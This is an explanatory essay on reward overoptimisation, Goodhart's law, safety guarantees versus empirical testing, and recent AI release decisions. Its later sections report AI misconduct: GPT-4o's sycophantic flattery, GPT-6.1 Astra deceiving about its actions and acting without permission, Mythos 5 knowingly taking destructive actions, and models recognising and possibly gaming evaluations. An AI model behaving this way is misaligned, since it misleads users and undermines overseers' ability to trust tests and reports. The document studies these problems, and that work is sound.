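Without a penalty, every policy did much worse than the base policy. With the chi-squared penalty, policies improved on the base policy in all five environments, and by a very large amount for insulin, where the KL penalty on actions gave no improvement. The evidence for replacing KL in language models is weaker, because the two penalties differed by 0.13 there, while the KL result had a standard deviation of 0.27 between runs. Each figure is for the penalty strength that worked best, and a developer who cannot observe the true reward could not choose the strength that way.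 However, chi-squared penalties did well over a wider range of strengths.

The theoretical case for chi-squared divergence is stronger when errors have heavy tails. In the earlier example, as the policy shifted toward rarer and larger errors, the KL divergence fell almost to zero, while the chi-squared divergence rose from about 10,000 to about 100 million.

Even the right penalty does not always lead to improvement. For every $r$ between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct an environment in which some policy improves both the proxy and the true reward, but no policy has a guaranteed gain above zero.

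### Where the correlation comes from

People have to supply $r$. Held-out tests usually measure the share of pairs that a reward model ranks correctly, and converting this share to a correlation requires a further assumption. If both rewards follow bell curves and the judges make no mistakes, 86% agreement corresponds to a correlation of 0.9, and 75% agreement to 0.71. This conversion fails for the reward model in the first table, which agrees with people on 98% of pairs but has a correlation of only 0.80 because its rare errors are so large.

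Laidlaw and colleagues offer a more direct route. If the average squared error of the learned reward is at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the variance of the true reward, then $r$ is at least $1-\varepsilon$. But measuring that error requires someone to put a number on each answer's true reward, not just say which of two answers is better.

Rare errors also make $r$ hard to estimate. If developers check the example reward model on 50 answers, there is a 61% chance that none of them is bad. The measured correlation would then be 1, the penalty would be zero, and the formula would appear to permit unlimited optimisation. With 200 answers the chance is still 13%. A careful developer would use a lower confidence limit for $r$, but calculating one requires an assumption about how large the unseen errors might be.

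Finally, $r$ has to be the correlation with what people care about. If the reward model has learned the raters' mistakes, the theorem will guarantee an improvement in the wrong quantity.

### Stopping before the path turns

Besides using penalties, developers can limit optimisation by stopping training early. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) use the angle between the proxy and the true reward to work out when to stop.

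In the space of visit frequencies described earlier, each policy is a point and each reward function is a direction. The possible policies fill a solid shape with flat faces, and training moves the policy through this shape towards higher proxy reward. Inside the shape, the policy can move exactly in the proxy's direction, and the true reward rises as long as the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction are less than 90 degrees apart. When the policy reaches a face, it has to turn and move along that face. The proxy reward still rises, but less steeply, and with each further turn it becomes more likely that the true reward is falling.

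Suppose the true direction is at most $\theta$ degrees from the proxy's, and the next step is $\varphi$ degrees from the proxy's. In the worst case the step is $\varphi+\theta$ degrees from the true direction, so it is certain not to reduce the true reward only if $\varphi+\theta$ is at most 90. Training should therefore stop as soon as

$$\cos\varphi<\sin\theta$$

The left side is the proxy gain per unit of distance, as a fraction of the steepest possible gain. Developers can calculate it without knowing the true reward. With $\theta$ at 30 degrees, the threshold is one half. If the path climbs at the full rate in its first stretch, at 0.8 of that rate in the second and at 0.4 in the third, training should stop before the third stretch, where the true reward could fall. Karwowski and colleagues prove that if the rate of climb only decreases, this rule picks the point on the path with the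 best worst-case true reward.

Tests of the early-stopping rule on small simulated worlds with randomly drawn rewards gave 30,400 results. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases without the rule, and in none with it. However, early stopping lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. In most cases there was no decline to prevent, so stopping early had no benefit. The loss was smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward.

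This drawback might be acceptable if a decline in true reward would be disastrous. Developers could also collect more comparisons when they reach the stopping point, which would narrow the range of possible true rewards and let training continue. Karwowski and colleagues suggest this but leave most of it to future work.

The guarantee assumes that the developers have not underestimated the angle $\theta$. If they have, the policy may in the worst case decline as much as it would have without the rule. Measuring the correlation $r$ and converting it to an angle (0.9 is about 26 degrees) does not generally give $\theta$, because $r$ gives most weight to what the base policy often does. The angle that Karwowski and colleagues use, which is closely related to the STARC distance, also gives weight to behaviour that the base policy never shows. To estimate it, people have to judge unfamiliar behaviour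 as well as typical replies.

### Why a cautious policy can succeed where a greedy one fails

A single number such as $r$ or $\theta$ describes the whole reward model, but developers usually know that the model is more reliable about some replies than others. Zhu and colleagues' cautious policy takes this variation into account, unlike their greedy policy.

Suppose people compare several kinds of reply with a standard reply. They prefer one common kind to the standard in 6,000 of 10,000 comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry model, its estimated advantage is $\ln(6000/4000)$, about 0.41, with a standard error of 0.02. They prefer a rare kind in three of its four comparisons, which gives an estimated advantage of $\ln 3$, about 1.10, with a standard error of 1.15. A greedy policy always gives the rare kind because its estimated advantage is the highest.

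That choice could be right, but with many rare kinds it is usually a mistake. Suppose there are 20 rare kinds, each compared four times, and each has a true loss rate of 60%. Each has an 18% chance of winning at least three of its four comparisons, so there is a 98% chance that at least one of them does, and the greedy policy will then pick it. Collecting another million comparisons of the common kind would not prevent this.

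A pessimistic policy subtracts a margin of error from each score before choosing. With a margin of two standard errors, the common kind scores 0.36 and the rare kind −1.21, so the policy chooses the common kind.

In simplified form, the proof needs only three steps. Let $\hat r(y)$ be the estimated reward of reply $y$ and $w(y)$ a margin such that, with high probability, every estimate is within its margin of the truth. Let $\hat y$ be the reply with the highest value of $\hat r-w$, and $y^*$ the reply that is really best. Then

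$$r(\hat y)\;\ge\;\hat r(\hat y)-w(\hat y)\;\ge\;\hat r(y^*)-w(y^*)\;\ge\;r(y^*)-2\,w(y^*)$$

The regret is at most twice the margin for the best reply. Knowing little about the other replies doesn't weaken this bound, because a wide margin only makes the policy less likely to choose them. For a greedy policy, the same argument gives a bound that includes the margin of whichever reply the policy chose, and that margin can be very large.

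This is why the theorem requires the data to cover only the best reply, but nobody knows in advance which reply that is. If the best reply is unlike anything in the data, a pessimistic policy will choose the best of the replies that resemble the data. Since developers usually draw their comparisons from the base policy, a penalty for moving away from that policy is a rough form of pessimism.

Pessimism also does not protect against a wrong model of human judgement. If raters mistakenly favour a certain kind of reply, more comparisons narrow the margin around the wrong value, and the policy relies on it more.

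### How much reward a given number of comparisons can support

In Zhu and colleagues' theorem, quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the bound on regret. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives a much less favourable result for how far any policy can improve on the base policy, given $M$ comparisons and a limit $K$ on its KL divergence from the base policy.

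In their model, the true rewards of the possible replies are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each reply has a probability $p$ of being a suitable answer to a given prompt. People make the comparisons without knowing which prompt will come up. The average gain in true reward is then at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The limit from $K$ comes from a standard inequality. The gain is at most $K/t+t\sigma^2/2$ for every positive number $t$, and minimizing this over $t$ gives $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The limit from $M$ arises because the comparisons involve at most $2M$ replies and, since the rewards are independent, give no information about any other reply. A policy can therefore do no better than give the best suitable reply in the data, and the best of many draws from a bell curve improves very slowly as the number of draws grows.

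If $p$ is 1 and people make 100,000 comparisons, the ceiling is 4.94 standard deviations above average. With a million comparisons it is 5.39, so ten times as many comparisons raise it by only 9%. With 100,000 comparisons, increasing the KL divergence beyond about 12.2 does not raise the ceiling. If only one reply in a hundred suits a given prompt, the ceiling for 100,000 comparisons falls to 3.90.

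Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can get reasonably close to this ceiling. With $M$ comparisons, people can compare every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ replies. For example, 100,000 comparisons are enough to rank 447 replies completely, and the best of these is about 3.0 standard deviations above average. The result keeps the same general form when raters make mistakes, provided the mistakes follow the Bradley-Terry model.

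To test the law, they used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters to compare replies from a smaller language model. They trained proxy reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They then used each proxy to pick the best of up to 8,192 replies to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest average gold score across the numbers of replies they tried. They repeated this with a method that approximates training with a KL penalty, and with noisy labels, about a third of which were wrong.

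The predicted curve, of the form $a+b\sqrt{\log M}$, accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks when the labels were correct, and for about 95% to 96% when they were noisy. For the smallest proxy with correct labels, a curve based on $\sqrt M$ accounted for only 80% and a straight line for 57%. But a curve based on $\log M$ did almost as well as the predicted curve, and slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels, and the two have nearly the same shape over this range of $M$. The experiment is therefore good evidence that returns diminish quickly, but only weak evidence for the square root in the predicted curve.

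The researchers needed the gold model to find the peak that the law describes. A developer has no such model and would have to find the peak with fresh human judgements. The theory also doesn't explain the decline after the peak. It assumes an ideal proxy that gives each reply its expected true reward given the data, so extra optimisation neither helps nor harms. Real proxies fall short of this ideal, and optimising them further can lower the true reward.

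The law's main premise is that the replies' rewards are independent. Zhu and colleagues assume nearly the opposite, that a limited number of known features determine every reply's reward, so each comparison gives information about replies that nobody has compared. This is why comparisons are so much more useful in their theorem. How much structure human values have is an empirical question, and the same question applies to Marklund and colleagues' similar assumption of independence. The law also assumes that people choose all the comparisons beforehand, so it doesn't cover developers who keep collecting comparisons on the policy's latest replies.

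### Holding out whole requirements

More comparisons of the same kind may not reveal what else people care about. An assistant can do well on thousands of new factual questions even though nobody has tested whether it is tactful with the bereaved. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) proposes that developers hold whole requirements out of training, as well as single examples.

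Their framework, Aligned-PAC learning, is named after the standard theory of "probably approximately correct" learning, which bounds how well a system will do on new examples from the same source. A requirement has three parts: a loss that measures how badly the system does, a range of situations in which that loss matters, and a threshold for an acceptable average loss. A self-driving car might have one requirement to imitate human drivers on ordinary roads and another to avoid collisions in rare emergencies. Once the car meets the threshold for ordinary driving, further improvement there does not count and cannot make up for collisions.

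The requirements used in training are a sample from a population of requirements. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua measure the average squared amount by which the system exceeds the threshold, once for the training requirements and once for the population. The difference between these two averages is the misalignment gap. If both the gap and the training violations are small, the system does well on requirements it has never encountered.

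In their simplest scheme, the evaluators draw $N$ fresh requirements from the population and $N$ from the training set, and test the system on $k$ new examples of each. To estimate the gap to within $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, it is enough to take

$$N=\left\lceil\frac{8\ln(4/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}\right\rceil,\qquad k=\left\lceil\frac1\epsilon\right\rceil$$

For an error of 0.1 with 95% confidence, evaluators need 3,506 fresh requirements and ten examples of each. An equal number of draws from the training set brings the total to 70,120 examples. The result holds for a network of any size if the evaluators freeze the system before the test.

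An error of 0.1 is large here, because losses lie between 0 and 1 and a system that exceeded every threshold by 0.1 would have an average squared violation of only 0.01, which this test could easily miss. Measuring the gap to within 0.01 with the same scheme requires about 350,000 requirements and 70 million examples. With a more elaborate scheme, the number of examples grows with $1/\epsilon^2$ instead of $1/\epsilon^3$.

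Smaller tests can be enough when evaluators can tell for certain whether the system meets each requirement. If they draw 300 requirements at random and the system meets all of them, the $3/n$ rule gives an upper bound of about 1% on the share of requirements it violates.

No calculation can supply the population of requirements, so in practice people write a list, train on part of it and test on the rest. Success on the test shows that the system can meet other requirements of the sort those people think of. Anything they all forget will be missing from both parts. Many items may also be variations on one idea rather than independent draws, in which case 3,506 of them provide much less evidence than the formula assumes. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua accept that choosing requirements that faithfully capture people's intentions remains an open problem.

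### The cost of agreeing about many things

All of these methods need human judgements, and the number of things to judge could be very large. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, studies how much communication a person and a machine need before they agree.

In this framework, the two parties have a list of objectives, each a function that gives every possible state of a task a value between 0 and 1. The parties have different information and initial beliefs, and they take turns sending messages, such as their current estimates of the value. They agree on an objective once their estimates are within $\varepsilon$ of each other with probability greater than $1-\delta$. This differs from held-out agreement because both parties revise their views along the way.

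If the parties start with the same beliefs, the number of messages need not depend on how many states the task has. As Nayebi recounts, Aaronson had shown that it is at most of the order of $1/(\delta\varepsilon^2)$, which is 2,000 for $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$. A person and a machine can't be expected to share all their initial beliefs. For two parties without that advantage and a single objective, Nayebi proves an upper bound of the order of

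$$D+\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2\delta^2}$$

where $D$ is the number of states. The second term is 40,000 in the example, but $D$ can be far larger. A task with 50 yes-or-no features has $2^{50}$ states, about a million billion. With more objectives, the term in $D$ grows in proportion to their number and the other term with its cube.

Nayebi also proves lower bounds, since an upper bound alone would not rule out a better method. They show that no exchange of messages can avoid the overhead when the number of objectives or parties grows exponentially, even if the parties are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power. For parties with limited computing power and noisy messages, the overhead grows exponentially with the number of states, objectives and parties.

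This is a reason to doubt that people could ever check a machine's values one by one across everything they care about. It is much weaker evidence about any particular system, because the bounds allow for objectives with no structure that would make agreement easier. If a few principles determine the value of most states, people and machines may be able to agree on the principles without going through each state. Nayebi also looks for conditions like this, which let the parties avoid the explosion in the number of states.

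Whether such principles exist for a given task is an empirical question, and people still have to decide which objectives go on the list. They also need evidence other than the agreement itself that the estimates are right, because a doctor and a machine can exchange messages until they agree on how much a treatment would benefit a patient and both still be wrong.

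## How theorists and laboratories weigh proof against agreement

Stuart Russell wants proofs that a machine benefits the people it serves. Jan Leike, first author of the 2018 agenda on reward modelling, would also welcome theorems about learned values. They disagree more about what developers should rely on while no such theorems exist, a question AI companies face every time they release a model.

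### The case for requiring a guarantee

Russell and 16 other researchers argue for proof in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024). They want developers of sufficiently risky systems to demonstrate safety before release, as the makers of aircraft and nuclear power plants must. They argue that experimental tests alone can't demonstrate safety, because testers may find some failures and miss worse ones. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT in detail for several months, but users got round its safety precautions within a day of its release. Attackers also choose their inputs, so a tester's results are little evidence of safety if the attackers are more skilled than the tester.

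One of their examples is a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in. They conclude that its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. The evidence for this is weak, since a car that averages one failure per million miles has a 37% chance of driving a million miles without one. The 95% upper bound is about three failures per million miles. Even that bound could stop holding if other drivers get used to such cars and become more aggressive around them.

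They also use bridges to show what theory can add. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but a deeper understanding of engineering later helped bring the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. This is good evidence that theory can improve on trial and error. But bridge engineers already know that people want the bridge to stay up, so they don't have to infer it from anyone's behaviour.

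### What the guarantee is relative to

The proposed guarantee needs a world model, which predicts mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier then checks the system, or each of its outputs, against both. For a household robot, the specification might limit the chance of injuring anyone, and the world model would cover how the robot's arm moves and where people might be standing. A typical guarantee then has the form

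$$P_M(\text{the plan violates } S)\le\delta$$

where $M$ is the world model, $S$ the specification and $\delta$ the accepted risk. The probability is the one that $M$ assigns, so the guarantee is only as good as the model.

Dalrymple and colleagues show how to allow for errors in the model $M$. If $M$ is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each of $n$ steps, a plan proved safe within $M$ is safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. If $\epsilon$ is one in 10,000, this lower bound is about 90% over 1,000 steps and 37% over 10,000.

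That formula assumes that $S$ is correct. If there is also a 5% chance that the specification approves a plan that people would reject, the 90% falls to about 85%. The 5% has to be the error rate for the plan the system chooses, and that rate can be much higher if the system searches many plans for one that passes.

Dalrymple and colleagues reduce this danger by requiring a specification that the system can satisfy completely, so that it has no reason to keep searching. The earlier reward model gives its top score to the 1% of answers that are bad. Suppose it scores the good answers at their true rewards, which are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the system gives the first answer that scores above 0.8, about 5% of its answers will be bad and the average true reward will be 0.81, which is better than picking the highest score from any number of answers. If the threshold is 0.99, half of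 its answers will be bad and the average will be about zero. A specification that the system can fully satisfy therefore helps only if its threshold isn't too high for the reward model's accuracy.

One objection is that the world is too complicated to model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and that if an AI could carry out elaborate dangerous plans, accurate prediction must be possible. But an accurate model might still be too complex for people to check. Their best reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit.

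People are among the hardest things to model, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a range of possible human behaviour and requiring the specification to hold for all of it, instead of predicting exactly what anyone will do. This works well for collisions, because a robot can slow down enough to be safe whichever way a person steps. It is much less useful for values, because a list of everything someone might do doesn't show which of those things they would be glad to have done.

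### Specifications learned from people

Developers could learn a reward function from people, use it as the specification, and then prove that the system respects it. Dalrymple and colleagues list serious difficulties with this approach. Most kinds of data don't identify a unique reward function, and many learning methods are very sensitive to mistakes in the model of human behaviour. Two of the co-authors, Skalse and Abate, proved several of the results behind these objections. People also can't read a learned reward model as they would a written rule, so they can't easily check what they are asking the verifier to enforce. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that reward learning needs much more work before it can be a reliable source of specifications. Assistance games might let someone prove that a robot benefits a person, but they have many of the same difficulties.

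The alternatives mostly avoid having to learn broad values. Engineers can write narrow rules, such as one that forbids a DNA synthesiser from ever making certain pathogens. They can also specify the behaviour of a whole system when they can't specify its parts. For example, they can state that a self-driving car must not hit a pedestrian, even though nobody can write an exact formula for what a pedestrian looks like to a camera. Both approaches become harder as tasks become more open-ended. To verify that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, someone would have to define harm, and the world model would have to predict what happens when people follow the advice.

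Dalrymple and colleagues expect better AI to help, for example by finding cases where two proposed specifications give different results. In a dispute about values, someone would then have to ask people which result was right.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks ways of obtaining a specification by how much safety each would provide if it worked. A panel of human judges relying on intuition is near the bottom, and a complete formal account of everything people might want in every context is at the top. The ranking is a useful list of ambitions, but it leaves out how likely each method is to succeed. A panel of judges is available today, while nobody knows how to write the complete account.

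### The case for relying on evidence

In 2018, Leike and colleagues thought that formal verification of practical systems might soon be within reach. Other researchers had by then verified neural networks with over a million parameters. Leike has since made a practical objection to proofs about large networks. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, up to 175,000 times as many as those verified networks. A theorem about a network of that size has to include the network, so it would take up at least 175 gigabytes, or about as much text as 175,000 long books.

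One published reply is that GPT-3's abilities may not need 175 billion parameters. A much smaller network, with a different starting point or different training data, might have the same abilities and allow a shorter theorem. Nobody has ruled this out, but the theorem would apply only to the smaller network, so developers would have to find and deploy that network instead.

A stronger answer, from Dalrymple and colleagues, is that people don't need to read the proof. A computer can check it with a program of a few hundred lines, and people only have to understand that program. The verifier can also check a system's plans one at a time, in which case the theorem needn't mention the network that produced them. However, learned values add back some of the theorem's size. If the specification contains a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the theorem has to include those parameters. A computer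 can easily store six gigabytes, but people can't check that much by reading it.

The 2018 agenda also aimed for less than proof of safety. Leike and colleagues considered complete trust impossible and unnecessary, and wanted enough evidence to say with confidence that new systems are more aligned than current ones. Tests suit such comparisons. But a more capable system can do more harm with the same faults, so a slightly better record may not be good enough. The agenda accordingly accepts that more capable systems need a higher degree of trust.

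The agenda also looked for ways to make evidence easier to collect. Developers can train a reward model separately from the policy and test each on its own. They could also divide the policy in two, so that one part writes a plan that people can read and approve before the other part carries it out. This depends on the agenda's assumption that, for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it.

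In their 2018 agenda, Leike and colleagues wanted developers to produce safety certificates, which they defined as evidence that could convince an outsider, such as a score on a secret test or a machine-checkable proof. In their 2024 paper, Dalrymple and colleagues also accept empirical methods that need fewer resources, alongside other methods. Both groups would therefore use both empirical evidence and proof, but Dalrymple and colleagues consider tests inadequate for dangerous systems, while Leike and colleagues considered proof a welcome addition that was mostly unavailable.

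### ARIA's change of course

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) tried to put the case for proof into practice through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that David Dalrymple launched and Nora Ammann now directs. Ammann writes in the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that the original aim was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. Another aim was to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a gatekeeper, a system that checks the AI's outputs before they take effect.

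ARIA had set aside £18 million to fine-tune machine-learning systems for this work. In late 2025 it moved away from that plan and has since put the money into tools for mathematical modelling and verification. Ammann says this was because frontier AI had advanced faster than the programme expected. ARIA concluded that broadening the tools would achieve more than building specialised AI systems to use them.

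The second change concerned the gatekeeper. Ammann writes that timely international agreement on one has become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient. ARIA adds that events disproved its hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper does little to reduce risk if people can get a similar system without one. ARIA cancelled a planned second round of funding for applications that link software to physical systems, let the existing projects finish, and made cybersecurity its main area of application.

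None of these reasons is about learned values. ARIA didn't try and fail to prove something about a learned reward function. Success in cybersecurity won't show that such proofs are possible either, because engineers there can often write the specification themselves instead of inferring it from human behaviour. For example, they can specify that a program must never open a file for someone without the right key.

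The new plan makes the question of values more pressing. Ammann expects that as AI takes over finding proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully. She lists how to find out and combine people's preferences as one of the programme's open problems. The goal is a specification close to what the people affected would endorse on reflection, which is much harder to establish than whether they approved of it when asked.

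### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, after favourable tests, but withdrew it within days because it had made the model too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

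OpenAI trained GPT-4o with several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users liked the replies. An update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, changed how memory was used and included more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

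OpenAI didn't publish the weights of these signals, but a hypothetical example shows how changes that pass separate tests can fail together. Suppose the main signal scores an honest reply 0.20 higher than a flattering one, and two new signals each score the flattering reply 0.12 higher. Adding either new signal alone leaves the honest reply ahead by 0.08, but adding both puts the flattering reply ahead by 0.04, so training makes flattering replies more common.

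Before release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared sets of questions. The results generally looked good, including those on behaviour. The company then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But such tests partly measure how often users press thumbs-up, and the updated model had been trained with that kind of feedback as a reward. A good result was therefore likely whether or not the model had become more helpful.

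Some expert testers who spent time talking to the model reported that its behaviour felt slightly off, though they were mainly concerned about tone and style and didn't explicitly identify sycophancy. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process, even though its Model Spec, a written description of how its models should behave, discouraged it. The company gave more weight to favourable measurements than to a few people's unease.

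The release ran from Thursday 24 April to Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from user feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

A theorem about the reward would not necessarily have prevented this. Laidlaw and colleagues' bound could at best have guaranteed higher user ratings, and the ratings were the problem. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the incident, OpenAI admitted that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

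OpenAI also promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when it can't measure them precisely and the A/B tests look good. It added tests for sycophancy, promised to give more weight to expert testers' impressions, and planned to let some volunteers try certain models before release.

Supporters of an empirical approach can point out that people noticed the fault within days and reversed it. They could do so because the fault was common and the previous version still existed. But about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, some for very personal advice, so even a short release could do harm.

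### What Anthropic reports about Claude Opus 5.5

AI companies now publish much more about how their models behave. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 with a system card, which describes the model's tests and the company's judgement of its risks. The most comprehensive alignment test is an automated behavioural audit, which examines what the model does in simulated scenarios. The audit used roughly 2,000 scenarios, according to Franzen (2026) in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*.

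Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports the best scores of any model so far on this audit. The company found Opus 5.5 much less likely than recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse or to go beyond the limits it was given. Anthropic had also added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents, but it acknowledges that the testing still has limitations.

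Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 also reports less favourable results. When tested as an agent without the extra safeguards that Anthropic adds for customers, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model the company evaluated. In longer conversations, it handled questions about biological weapons better than its predecessor but did worse on surveillance and influence operations. A developer who needs a model that refuses to help with surveillance should give more weight to the surveillance result than to the overall audit.

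The same document gives Anthropic's broadest conclusion, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low. Three weeks earlier, the company's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 had explained that Anthropic no longer called the risk "very low" because disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. The record audit scores of Opus 5.5 did not lead Anthropic to restore the earlier rating. That seems reasonable, because a real incident can reveal a kind of failure that thousands of simulated scenarios left out.

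Outside evaluation doesn't necessarily fill this gap. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested Opus 5.5 before release but focused on whether it could greatly accelerate AI research. METR explicitly did not try to assess the model's alignment, so its involvement doesn't independently support Anthropic's claims about values.

A judgement about catastrophic risk needs more than test scores, since no acceptable test can include the catastrophe. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, builds an argument around the company's tests. It first gives reasons to expect little misalignment, based on experience with previous models and the incentives in training. It then presents the results of the alignment assessment and claims that the risk of contamination or of Goodhart's law is small. Third, it argues that the model couldn't have undermined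 the assessment, partly because the model was unreliable on complex tasks.

This third part matters because test results are poor evidence if the model can manipulate them. But it relies on models being unreliable, so it gets weaker as they improve. The argument needs other support once a model becomes reliable, which is when a mistake about the model's values would do the most harm.

### Safety cases and GPT-6.1 Astra

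A report that combines tests and reasoning in this way resembles a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Dalrymple and colleagues also want safety cases, and would accept empirical or theoretical arguments that give a quantifiable guarantee. Most claims about learned values don't yet meet that condition. A rating of "low" gives no probability, so nobody can check it against a numerical limit.

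OpenAI outlined its own approach in guidelines on 29 September 2026. As quoted in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the company treats safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power is difficult. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not later use of the model. They advise developers to remove training tasks that reward cheating, penalise models that try to exploit their tests, and hide a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders. Hiding the reasoning is meant to keep it useful to monitors, because a model rewarded for its reasoning may learn to make it look good.

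That week OpenAI also cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model had done worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in two areas: it was more deceptive about which actions it had taken, and it sometimes continued without asking permission or used outside tools when this might be unsafe. thezvi quotes these details at length in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

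OpenAI overrode its testers' concerns with GPT-4o, but this time poor results stopped a release. Tests are strongest as grounds for stopping a release, because one clear case of deception shows that a model can deceive, while many honest answers don't show that it can't. OpenAI hopes to use the same underlying model for further reinforcement learning. If it repeatedly adjusts the training until the model passes the same tests, a pass will be weaker evidence than it would have been the first time.

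In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI reports that it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It also states that it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so during research it depends heavily on restricting what models can reach. These restrictions allow for the possibility that a model's values are wrong, whatever the tests show.

The claims that researchers and companies make about learned values therefore have different kinds of support.

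| Claim | Who makes it | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 is less likely than recent models to exceed its limits | Anthropic | Tests in simulated situations |
| GPT-6.1 Astra is more deceptive than its predecessor | OpenAI | Tests before release |
| The risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low | Anthropic | An argument that draws on tests and real incidents |
| Opus 4.6 could not have undermined its alignment assessment | Anthropic | An argument from its limited abilities |
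| A reward function learned from behaviour ranks all policies correctly in the original environment | Skalse and Abate | A proof that assumes the right human model and unlimited data |

The proof supports the most precise claim, but it applies to an idealised learner. The claims that matter to users are about released or nearly released models, and the companies support these with tests and arguments.

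### When a model recognises the test

Every claim that depends on tests is weaker if the model can tell when it is being tested. In its assessment of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic found significant rates of evaluation awareness and of reasoning about being graded. The model did not always state this awareness. Anthropic also reported that Claude Sonnet 5 said significantly more often than earlier models that it was being tested.

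The effect on a clean record is easy to calculate in the worst case. Suppose a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, which happens a share $a$ of the time, and otherwise fails at the same rate $p$ as in real use. The failure rate in testing is then $(1-a)p$. If the model passes $n$ independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on $p$ is about

$$\frac{3}{n(1-a)}$$

After 2,000 clean tests, the bound is 0.15% if the model never recognises a test, 0.3% if it recognises half of them, and 3% if it recognises 95%. If it recognises every test, there is no bound. Researchers who count only the tests the model says it recognises might set $a$, the share recognised, at 50% when the true figure is 95%, and their bound would be ten times too low.

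A model that recognises a test won't necessarily behave differently, but, as Santos-Grueiro argues, the test results can't show whether it does. OpenAI's guidelines recommend tracking how often models recognise tests and setting thresholds that block further progress. This limits the problem only as far as developers can detect that recognition.

Dalrymple and colleagues use this as an argument for proof, because a verifier that checks every output against a specification gives the same result whether or not the system classifies the situation as a test. For learned values, developers get this advantage only if they already have a specification they trust.

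Researchers can also look for evidence inside the model. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal. The company's analysis of the model's internal workings indicated that the model was aware these actions were transgressive while it took them. If that reading is right, the model had learned what people would object to and did it anyway. It might still have scored perfectly on those cases in a test that asked it to predict human judgements.
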